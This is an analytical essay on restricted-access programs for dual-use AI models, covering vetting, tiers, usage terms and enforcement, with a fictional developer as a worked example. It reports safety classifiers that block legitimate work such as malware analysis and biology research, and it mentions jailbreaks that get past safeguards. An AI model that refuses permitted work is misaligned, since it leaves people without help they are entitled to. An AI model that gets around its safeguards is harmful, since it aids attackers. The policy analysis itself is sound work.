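# Rules for Access to Restricted AI Capabilities: Usage Terms, Misuse Thresholds, Enforcement and Consequences

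## What restricted access is and what makes its rules credible

Under a restricted access program, an AI developer gives vetted users a model, or a less guarded version of one, that the public cannot use. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind the Claude and GPT models, both ran such programs, mostly for biology researchers and people who defend computer systems. Every program needs rules about who may join, what they may do with the model, who watches them, and what happens to those who break the terms. The harder task is to write rules that a tempted user will take seriously and that the developer will still apply when a large customer breaks them.

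A company may withhold a model from the public but give some users access because its abilities are dual use, meaning that they serve both legitimate work and people who want to cause harm. Finding flaws in software is the clearest case. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic used a model named Claude Mythos Preview to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's own developers, and that the model found thousands. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, for 27 years, and it allowed an attacker to crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw, but an attacker with the same model could have found it and kept it secret.

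A general release would therefore have given the model's capabilities to attackers as well as defenders. Withholding the model entirely would have left the flaws unfixed, and attackers would probably have been able to exploit them before long. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Restricted access lets defenders use that interval to fix flaws. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". That seems right, but only if the model's developer can tell defenders from attackers when granting access, and if the people it admits continue to act as defenders. Vetting helps with the first condition, but once people have access, the developer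 depends on its rules and on somebody enforcing them.

A developer can also try to safeguard a model well enough to release it to everyone. The usual tool is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks or flags those that look dangerous. A flag is an automated signal, not yet reviewed by a human, that a request or account may break the rules. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms, described in the *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 System Card*. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards around biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that when a Fable 5 user asked for something risky, the software passed the request to a weaker model that could not complete it.

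Guards like these can fail when someone finds a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, which gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, ran for over 1,000 hours without turning up a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but it covers only what those testers thought to try. Guards can also fail by stopping legitimate work. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate science and security work would go to the weaker model too. Some of this is hard to avoid, because a request to find the weak points in login code can read the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker.

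A restricted access program avoids the problem of judging requests by their text alone, because it also checks who the user is. But admitted users face a weaker technical barrier, so the usage terms, the contract clauses on what they may and may not do, have to prevent some of the misuse that the classifier blocks for everyone else.

### From structured access to verification programs

The idea of restricting access predates the models that made it urgent. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the observation that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file people can copy and alter, and a tool they can use. A developer that hands over the file loses control of the tool. It cannot take the file back, stop the recipient from passing it on, or stop anyone from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. So even a system built only for good purposes is dual use,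 because somebody can modify it.

Releasing only part of the information doesn't help much either. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could generate text only if they found substitute code online, and those who did had the full model. Shevlane concluded that there is no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough to do only good. The alternative is to keep the model on the developer's own servers and give users access to only some of its abilities. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020, using most of the parts of a modern access program. It sorted uses into those it considered safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case, and it could monitor users and cut off those who broke the rules.

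On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives the model's large increase in capabilities as the reason. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the company's statement that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which Anthropic ties safeguards to capability levels. The best-known case of restricted release therefore rested on Anthropic's judgment, not on a preset rule, and the company could have decided otherwise.

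Within days, OpenAI followed with *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), dated 14 April, which introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work. OpenAI said it was widening a program begun in February to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, but only those in the highest tiers would get the new model. A tier is a level of access with its own permitted activities, evidence required for entry, and security duties. Anthropic had chosen organizations whose software very many people depend on, whereas OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective criteria such as identity checks. Two days later, OpenAI announced a biology model in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), offering it at first only to qualified business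 customers in the United States. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments.

By June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also foresaw a need for hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to have the most advanced tools, far more than the expanded program included.

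Access to restricted models has expanded beyond a small, hand-picked group of companies. In September, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide. In October, Anthropic reorganized its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), to which security teams apply, from a single level of access into three tiers, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. By late November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest of the restricted models, was available to vetted organizations through two standing programs, one for security and one for the life sciences. A program that takes applications from strangers needs written rules because it can't rely on the informal conversations that settle many questions among a dozen companies that know each other.

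### Rules of engagement

Soldiers use the term "rules of engagement" for rules that settle in advance who may do what, and when. During the Korean War, American and Soviet aircraft shot each other down in at least five fights, any of which might have drawn the two nuclear powers into a larger conflict. *Rules of Engagement* (1994), an article in the *Military Law Review*, suggests that these clashes prompted the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to issue "Intercept and Engagement Instructions" in November 1954. Staff officers called these instructions rules of engagement, and the Joint Chiefs formally adopted the term in 1958. Gregory Daddis, writing in Perspectives Daily (2025), also dates the first common set of American rules to 1954 and attributes it to fear of unintended escalation.

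Later rules for ground troops allow soldiers in peacetime operations to use force only against a hostile act or clear hostile intent, and only as much as the threat requires. Many versions prescribe a sequence, such as a spoken warning and then perhaps a warning shot, and name the rank of commander who must approve a given weapon. Soldiers cannot see intent, so the drafters substitute something they can see. A uniformed soldier who aims a machine gun from a prepared position may count as showing hostile intent, whatever that soldier privately means to do. Drafters of usage terms face the same problem, because a provider can see a user's requests but not the user's purposes. The counterpart in a restricted access program is a misuse threshold, which states what kind of evidence, and how much of it, requires a given response to a user. The program also has a consequence schedule, a list fixed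 in advance of what follows from each kind of breach.

The military analogy is imperfect because the American forces classified their exact definitions of hostile act and hostile intent, so the other side did not know precisely what would draw fire. Civilian security testing is a better model, since the company and its testers work from the same document. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the term as detailed guidelines and constraints, set before a test begins, that authorize testers to carry out defined activities without asking again. Restricted access needs this shared knowledge too, but a user who knew exactly which wording triggers a classifier could reword requests to avoid it. The developer can keep the detection method private and still publish what it forbids, what evidence it will act on, and what it will then do.

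An ordinary acceptable use policy, a legally binding list of things users may not do with a model, supplies only part of what makes the rules for restricted access credible. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions, 69 of them in Anthropic's policy. The policies typically allow a developer to limit a user's queries or close the account. But developers alone decided what was acceptable, and they rarely disclosed how they enforced it. A user could learn that malware was prohibited without learning how much evidence would lead a developer to close an account. Klyman also argued that these policies shift responsibility from developers to users, and that they may restrain companies, which fear legal trouble, better than they restrain individuals. That would help programs whose members are mostly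 organizations, although individual employees still type the requests.

Even well-drafted rules can fail if people aren't trained in them. According to *Rules of Engagement*, few senior leaders in Vietnam felt that soldiers understood the rules before the My Lai massacre. The article mainly criticizes commanders for issuing such rules the way a legislature issues laws, as though publishing them were enough.

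### Five tests and an invented program

Suppose a fictional company, Halden, has a fictional model, Lantern, that is very good at finding software flaws. Halden has admitted 200 organizations, about as many as Glasswing had after its June expansion, and they have given access to 20,000 people. The average is 100 users per organization, but a large security firm might have 2,000 and an open-source project three. If each user sends 50 requests a day, Halden receives a million requests daily, far more than its staff could read. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless requests would produce about 100 false flags a day.

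One member makes software for hospitals. Its approved use (the work it described in its application and Halden accepted) is scanning its own code. An engineer there uses Lantern on a competitor's product.

Halden's rules can influence that engineer only if they meet all five of these conditions: the rules are clear, breaches can be detected, a named party must respond, the consequences are worth avoiding, and the rules survive commercial and political pressure.

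Clarity comes first because the engineer may mean well and plan to warn the competitor about anything they find. A rule that users may scan only code their organization owns or has written permission to test makes clear whether the scan is allowed, whatever the engineer's motive, while a ban on "malicious hacking" does not.

Someone also has to be able to see the breach. That depends largely on data retention, which means keeping prompts and answers for a set time so that reviewers can find misuse. Some customers want zero data retention, under which the developer keeps none. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit zero-retention use of its more permissive models, particularly where customers reach them through another company's platform and OpenAI can see less about who is asking and why. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention by default for its Mythos models. If the hospital-software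 firm reaches Lantern through a reseller and nobody stores or checks anything, Halden will never learn of the scan.

Suppose Halden's system raises a flag. The engineer's employer, the reseller and Halden could each assume that one of the others is dealing with it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) listed each party's responsibilities for monitoring and addressing misuse among the open questions about structured access. If a program doesn't assign those responsibilities, who acts will vary from case to case. A clause saying that Halden "may suspend" an account also doesn't oblige anyone to act. Weaknesses in detection and enforcement compound, even if the contract sounds strict. If Halden would notice half of such scans and act on half of those it noticed, the engineer would have a one-in-four chance of facing any consequences.

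How severe a penalty is depends on what the user stands to lose. An engineer who can borrow a colleague's login loses little when their own is revoked. Losing Lantern altogether could hurt the firm a great deal, but only while nobody else sells anything as good. If Anthropic was right that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months, exclusion will weaken as a penalty over time, and a program that relies on it alone will need other penalties.

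Whether rules hold up under pressure is the test a drafter can do least about. Shevlane raised the objection in 2022 that developers with a commercial interest in selling AI services may not make the right decisions about who gets access to what. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing, and participants could also reach Mythos Preview through their cloud platforms. If one of the three had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to discipline one of its own distributors, though there is no sign that any did. Similarly, Halden would find it much easier to suspend the hospital-software firm than Halden's largest reseller.

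Political pressure can loosen rules or tighten them. In September 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senior officers that they would no longer fight under "stupid rules of engagement". Daddis compares the speech with Cold War arguments that rules only help a ruthless enemy. In June 2026 a White House directive against use by foreign nationals led Anthropic to pause its two newest models for everyone, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

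Shevlane's remedy was to have governments or independent civil society bodies set the standards for access, which would take some decisions away from the developer. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for large security projects like Glasswing in the medium term, but it still runs the verification program that it expanded in October.

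## Choosing what to restrict and whom to admit

A drafter has to restrict particular activities rather than a whole model. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organizations can use, as the same underlying model. Their safeguards differ, so users can get them to do different things. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards made very little difference to public users there. If Anthropic had withheld the whole model, the public would also have lost its help with debugging, office work and many other tasks that raise no concern.

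An access program needs a list of activities before it chooses whom to admit, because the evidence an applicant should supply depends on what the applicant wants to do.

### Four categories of cyber use

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the June pause, it published the list its cybersecurity classifiers use. The company sorts activities into the list's four categories mainly by comparing how much a capability helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

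Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. They include writing or debugging malware, holding data for ransom, tampering with logs to hide an intrusion, and sabotaging a power or water system through its computers. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block them all. It concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but prohibits them anyway because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks.

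High-risk dual use is the everyday work of penetration testers and red teams. In a penetration test, a company authorizes testers to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. A red team does much the same while imitating a real adversary. Both write exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of a flaw, and both try to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. A criminal takes the same steps. Anthropic reasons that the only difference is the context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose authorization. A prompt gives a classifier little evidence of either. The company therefore expects to block this category on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". A restricted access program is one such control, and most of the capabilities it can offer are in this category.

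Low-risk dual use covers work that helps defenders more than attackers, such as scanning publicly reachable systems or testing the encryption protocols that protect web traffic. Benign use covers work with almost no potential for abuse, such as fixing known flaws, reading logs for signs of an intrusion, or taking malware apart to see how it works.

Anthropic splits the search for software flaws between the two middle categories. Finding a flaw that other widely available models can also find is low-risk, because attackers gain nothing new and the owner gets a chance to fix it. Finding one that those models can't easily find is high-risk. An activity can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk as other models improve.

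The classifiers don't follow these lines exactly. Anthropic adds a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Suppose Halden, the fictional developer of the Lantern model, receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. With a narrow margin, its classifier stops 90 of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, or about 2,000. With a wide margin, it stops 99 but wrongly blocks 20% of the rest, or about 20,000. The wide margin prevents nine more dangerous answers but blocks about 18,000 more safe requests. Whether that is worth it depends on what the nine answers would have led to, which Halden can't know.

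Anthropic says that it still blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests. These blocks extend to benign work too. Reverse engineering of malware counts as benign, yet Anthropic warned in its October guide to the Cyber Verification Program that public models might interrupt malware analysis, and suggested that professionals whose work was blocked apply for access. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic's public models block most cyber work. So much of what vetted users receive is permission to do things that Anthropic never thought very dangerous. It would therefore be odd to demand a red team's credentials before admitting someone who only wants to study malware.

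A drafter needs a second, shorter list of things that no user may do, however well vetted. In every tier, Anthropic bars mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Writing offensive tools is not on that list, and approved red teams may do it, though for the public much of this work would fall under the ban on malware. "Prohibited" in the four-category scheme thus means prohibited on the public model. Rules that use the same word for both lists will confuse people, including honest testers.

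Anthropic's restriction on biology was much cruder than the cyber list, which tries to block particular acts rather than a profession. In *Expanding support for scientists*, published in August 2026, Anthropic told biologists and chemists that the Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries, and that they would have to use the less capable Opus models for now. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, reported that an update the same month cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by roughly 85%. If that is right, Anthropic later decided it could allow most of the requests it had been diverting.

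### From application to decision

After choosing which activities to block, a developer has to decide who may still do them. Of the two companies' procedures, Anthropic's for cybersecurity is more fully documented. It starts with identity, moves on to evidence and security controls, and ends with a decision.

Anthropic first checks identity. Individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give a legal name, address and business registration number, and an owner or administrator must apply on everyone's behalf. A criminal can register a company too, so the check mainly establishes who will answer for a breach. This is still useful, because enforcing consequences requires knowing whom to hold responsible.

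Next, the applicant shows that it does security work. A description of that work is enough for the lowest tier. A penetration testing firm that wants a higher tier needs one item in its own name from a short list, such as a recognized testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalog, the public register of known software flaws. A smaller firm with none of these can show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, work order or client reference from the past 12 months. An in-house red team must prove that its employer runs a serious security program, name its leader and rough headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

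Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without the applicant's help, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This is sensible, but even verified evidence can't establish how an applicant will behave in the future. A credit in the CVE catalog shows that a firm once found a flaw and that somebody acknowledged it. That is evidence of skill, and perhaps of good conduct on that occasion, but not of what the firm's newest employee will do next year.

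The third step is meant to stop attackers from taking over honest users' accounts. All applicants must attest that they use multi-factor authentication, so that a password alone won't open the account, and that they replace their API keys, the codes that let software reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant authentication and prohibit long-lived keys. Red teams must also attest to background checks, devices that the organization controls, and limits on outbound network traffic.

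Anthropic enforces some of these controls through its own software, which keeps a workspace inactive if it has the wrong key settings. But Anthropic can't see from its servers whether a firm in another country ran its background checks, and the firm's attestation is only a promise. A drafter should know which controls the software can enforce and ask for documents for the rest.

Then comes the decision. Anthropic has published five grounds on which it may turn an organization down, which is more than most companies tell the people they reject:

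- the organization's main business falls outside defense;
- Anthropic can't confirm who the organization is or what it does;
- its legal environment creates a risk that someone will divert the capabilities or compel access to them;
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, who might repurpose what they receive;
- it doesn't meet the requirements of the tier it applied for.

An applicant that doesn't qualify for a high tier can still receive a lower one, and anyone Anthropic rejects may reapply after seven days. The short wait lets honest applicants quickly fix a mistake such as uploading the wrong certificate, but it also lets dishonest ones try different stories until one is accepted. Reviewers should therefore see every earlier application from the same people.

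### The three tiers compared

When the program had a single level of access, Anthropic had to treat a volunteer checking bug reports the same way as a professional penetration tester. The current tiers all include the same Claude models and differ only in their safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit and offensive tool development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research on the most severe techniques |
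| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Main evidence | Verified identity and a description of the work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer because of demand | None set |

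The caps in the upper tiers limit the number of users and make them easier to supervise, since a manager can plausibly know what 75 people are working on. The average organization in Halden's program has 100 users, so under a cap of 75 it would have to choose who gets access. Only members of the team named in the application may join, and every administrator counts as a user. An organization that exceeds its limit loses the tier's access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

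The lowest tier, Defense Access, is looser than it first appears. On Anthropic's Team plans, which smaller companies use, every user gets it, including people who do no security work. The tier also permits confirming that a flaw is real, which often means showing that somebody could exploit it, and that is close to what the next tier is for. Both problems are tolerable because the classifiers still block the worst requests, but a description of one's work and a two-day review are weak evidence for allowing anything beyond plainly defensive tasks.

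Few organizations receive Specialized Access, which follows an in-depth review that involves the US government. Running a power station doesn't by itself qualify an organization for it. Most power station operators need to defend their equipment, and Anthropic directs them to Defense Access.

### Daybreak and the life-science programs

OpenAI's program for security work, now called Daybreak, also began as a simpler scheme. In June, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, users could get GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards, or a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August the company replaced these options with two tiers above public access, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing, exploit development and similar tasks.

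Anthropic varies only the safeguards across tiers, whereas OpenAI also varies the models. OpenAI loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol for Blue members, but loosens those on its newer GPT-6.2 models only for Red members. Red members can also use models trained for security work, but they need further approval for the strongest, GPT-6 Cyber. This gives OpenAI finer control but makes the rules harder to follow, because a Blue member who switches to a newer model may find that a previously permitted request no longer works.

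OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with public safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. The test measured willingness more than skill, but the results suggest that drafters should concentrate on the rules for admission to Red. An attacker mistakenly admitted to Red would meet almost no refusals for this kind of work, whereas one admitted to Blue would get little help with it.

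Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which is stricter than what Anthropic requires of individuals. OpenAI doesn't set out user limits, review times or a list of accepted evidence for Red comparable to Anthropic's. It says that a purchase or contract can't guarantee admission, which is a useful written rule for its sales team. It also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. This fits poorly with its stated preference for objective criteria, because that ability seems hard to measure objectively.

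The life-science programs assess institutions more than individual skill. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for looser safeguards on the company's ordinary models. It asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, channels for reporting misconduct, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The form for the more capable GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access*, also requires a clear public benefit and a defined, approved need for each user. Neither route is open to researchers applying on their own. OpenAI's earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was even narrower, accepting only select institutions that already had service agreements, although OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards caused considerable friction for some researchers.

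Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, had enrolled only its first participants by late August, about three months before it began offering Mythos 5.2.

It is defensible to accept individual applicants in security but require an institution in biology. Security has a long tradition of independent researchers who find flaws from home, and excluding them would mean fewer people defending systems. Risky biology mostly needs a laboratory, and laboratories usually belong to institutions that already supervise their staff. However, a computational biologist between jobs has no way to apply for access at OpenAI, even with a good safety record.

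### How wide the door should be

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new center of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders may use the best tools. Security firms, which once competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on which models they can access.

One argument for wide admission is that narrow criteria can exclude people who maintain important software. A large bank can document its security department in an annual report, but many of the programs it runs on are open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse the code, and volunteers often maintain them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) acknowledges that these maintainers may lack the means to defend their projects, and announces $35 million in usage credits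 for organizations helping them. Credits don't help a maintainer whom the program rejects, so the individual route into Defense Access may matter more than the money.

Geography raises the same problem on a larger scale. When Glasswing expanded in June, the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Most countries were still outside the program. Their hospitals run much of the same software, and attackers can target them before Anthropic admits partners there.

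When an admitted company fixes a flaw in widely shared software, outsiders benefit too, because everyone who installs the update gets the fix. This is probably the best argument for having begun with companies like Apple and Microsoft. It doesn't apply to software that only one country's tax office uses, because nobody in the first group admitted has a reason to examine it.

The case for narrow admission is that access can be misused or diverted even after a correct decision to admit someone. Diversion means that access passes from the approved user to someone else through theft, resale or informal sharing. The risk of diversion grows with the number of users, even if each is carefully chosen. If each of Halden's 20,000 users had a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing Lantern or losing control of an account, Halden should expect about two incidents a year, or 20 if it had 200,000 users.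 OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the extra checks aren't expected to prevent all misuse.

Compelled access is harder to deal with, because the applicant may have done nothing wrong. A government could order an honest company to let its officials use the model and forbid the company to tell anyone. No certificate protects against that, so a developer that takes the risk seriously must sometimes refuse good organizations because of where they operate. This is unfair to them, though not irrational. The developer should at least tell applicants the ground for refusal. Otherwise, a firm that Anthropic refused because of its country's laws might reapply every seven days, each time with stronger evidence about something Anthropic never doubted.

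In August, Anthropic adopted a middle option between granting and refusing access, in which users receive a model's results without using it directly. It reasoned that the riskiest conduct requires direct access, where a user can try to steer the model toward harm. Someone who receives only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, can do much less. Customers of its scanning product, Claude Security, can therefore have Mythos 5 examine their code without prompting it. Under the Cyber Verification Program, a security firm can also be approved to run the model for clients who see only the finished report.

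This answers much of the case for wide admission, since a small hospital mostly wants its software fixed and doesn't want to write exploits. But a list of flaws is useful to anyone who has it, so the service must check that the customer owns the code or may test it. Without that check, the engineer at the hospital-software firm who pointed Lantern at a competitor's product could do the same with the scanner.

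Results-only access also raises a fairness problem. Anthropic's scanner ran on Mythos 5 from August. In October the company was working with chosen partners on similar products, but it wasn't yet reviewing product applications from other security vendors, who could only express interest. It has since begun accepting applications for tightly constrained defensive tools. There may have been good safety reasons for this order, but Anthropic was deciding when its competitors could use a model that its own product already used. A rule that Anthropic's products and its competitors' must pass the same review at the same time would remove the suspicion that it favored its own.

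On balance, wide admission seems right for defensive work and narrow admission for offensive work, and both companies roughly follow this approach. The weak point is that the evidence required for the offensive tiers favors firms with accreditations and annual reports. A new firm in a poor country will have neither, however able its staff. Anthropic's alternative route for small firms helps, and other developers should copy it.

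### When a restriction should end

Restrictions are harder to lift than to impose, because whoever lifts one will get the blame for the next attack. A program therefore needs written criteria from the start for when each restriction should end.

The principle for choosing what to restrict is Anthropic's distinction between flaws that other models can find and flaws that they can't. The company illustrates it with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A model that found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers greatly. Finding it today doesn't help them, because every scanner already detects it, so there is no longer a reason to block the same behavior.

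A workable test for relaxing restrictions would use a fixed set of tasks for each restricted activity. The developer runs the strongest freely available model on them, with its safeguards removed because attackers will remove them. Once that model completes a stated share of the tasks the restricted model can do, say nine tenths, the activity moves down a tier or opens to the public. But the last tenth may contain the most dangerous flaws, and those can stay restricted when the rest do not. Restrictions on activities with almost no defensive value, such as writing ransomware, needn't expire at all, because they barely hinder defenders.

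How often the developer should run the test depends on how fast the models that anyone can download improve. One of the latest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released in October 2026. Its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public.

The release of a strong open model should itself trigger a review. Suppose Lantern completes 80 of Halden's 100 test tasks and the best open model completes 20. If the next open model completes 72, the best model attackers can download goes from a quarter of Lantern's score to nine tenths of it in one release. With only an annual review, that change could go unnoticed for most of a year.

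Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The test would have to establish that Kimi is as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws, which the release date alone doesn't show. But because the weights are public, Moonshot can't withdraw the model, and no company will monitor the prompts of people who run it on their own machines.

Some critics conclude that restriction is pointless. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an essay against limits on biology, argues in passing that because Chinese models exist, regulation could only delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year. The estimate is plausible, and Anthropic wouldn't much dispute it, since it has said the purpose of Glasswing is to give defenders a window of time. The two sides really disagree about whether a delay of that length is worth anything.

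Delaying attackers' access to a capability can help a lot in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a pair of flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, reported them to Google, and waited for a fix before writing about them. An attacker who later uses an open model won't be able to exploit those flaws on computers that have been updated. But the delay only protects users if the flaws are fixed in that time, and in the same announcement OpenAI mentioned over 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system that it was still working with others to disclose and repair.

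The objection has more force in biology, where no software update will protect people from a pathogen and the time gained has to go into slower measures. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* urges governments to build the means of vetting and assurance before a model with comparable biological abilities arrives. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers trusted developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind to build defensive tools. It is doubtful that either can achieve much in under a year. A drafter who restricts biological capabilities to gain time should be able to name what will be finished by the end of the delay.

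Open models undermine the case for keeping admission narrow indefinitely. In April, when few outsiders had anything like Mythos Preview, refusing a competent defender denied them an advantage. Once attackers can download a strong model, refusing that defender leaves them worse equipped than the attackers. Programs should therefore require less evidence for defensive work as open models improve, and developers should publish the schedule for doing so before the first application arrives.

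## Writing the usage terms clause by clause

A developer needs a contract with each applicant it admits, and the usual rules for AI models are a poor starting point because most of them are lists of bans. Of the 30 policies Klyman compared in 2024, 26 banned misinformation, 26 banned harassment and only 7 banned weapons. Such a list doesn't help someone whose job is to break into computers with permission, since the same act is a crime without it. According to work Klyman cited, none of seven major developers at the time gave a comprehensive exemption even to researchers who were testing the developers' own models.

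Anthropic and OpenAI now write permissions as well as bans. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to look for flaws in a system without the owner's authorization. It exempts work on systems the user owns or operates, work the owner has authorized, and work within the scope of a bug bounty or published disclosure policy. This is an improvement on 2024, because whether a scan is allowed now depends on a fact that somebody could check. But a general policy still doesn't settle who may use a login, whether a security firm may work for its clients, or who pays when a test damages something.

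OpenAI addressed these questions in its Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, a set of extra terms added to a customer's main contract. In August 2026, the English text was under a thousand words long, and every customer encountered it when applying to the program, even through the Albanian application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*. The program is now called Daybreak, and OpenAI has reworded some of the rules on its help pages.

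### Truthful answers and approved use

OpenAI makes the answers on the application form part of the contract. The customer guarantees that the answers are true and must report material changes while it uses the program. A false answer is a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the contract. OpenAI can therefore remove an impostor without proving misuse. It might need only a few phone calls to find that a firm invented its security team, but investigating whether the firm attacked somebody could take months.

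The wording on changes is less careful. One sentence requires notice of material changes, but the next treats a failure to report any changed information as a material breach. Suppose the hospital-software firm had told Halden, on a similar form, that it had 100 users, and then added one more. The first sentence wouldn't require the firm to report the extra user, but under the second, not reporting it would be a material breach. No sensible developer would expel a customer for that, but a rule that nearly every customer breaks lets the developer expel whichever one it likes. The terms would be better if they named the changes that matter, such as a new owner, a new country of operation or a different kind of testing, and gave customers ten business days to report them.

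The second clause limits access to the customer's own staff and to "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", which OpenAI calls Approved Use Cases. This rules out plain crime and lending the model to a friend's company. But the permitted purposes cover the work of a whole profession, and a reviewer needs to know the particular work that the applicant described and the developer accepted. A firm that applied to scan its own code could start writing exploits without breaking this clause. It would have to tell OpenAI that its application answers had changed, but the addendum doesn't require it to wait for OpenAI's agreement.

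Anthropic ties permission more closely to the application. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email of 2 September, limits the customer to the use cases described in its application and reserves Anthropic's right to narrow or revoke access if the customer goes beyond them. The email doesn't restate those use cases and gives only general examples, such as basic penetration testing. If the two sides later disagree, they will have to go back to the form and argue about what the applicant meant. An approval letter should restate the accepted work in a sentence or two. Halden's letter to the hospital-software firm might read: "Lantern may examine source code that your company wrote, in your own test environment, until 30 June 2027."

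### What counts as abuse

OpenAI's August addendum defined cyber abuse as unauthorized access, exploitation, credential theft, malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to the next) and several other techniques. Only the first item includes the word "unauthorized", so on a literal reading a red team commits abuse when it exploits a flaw in its employer's own server.

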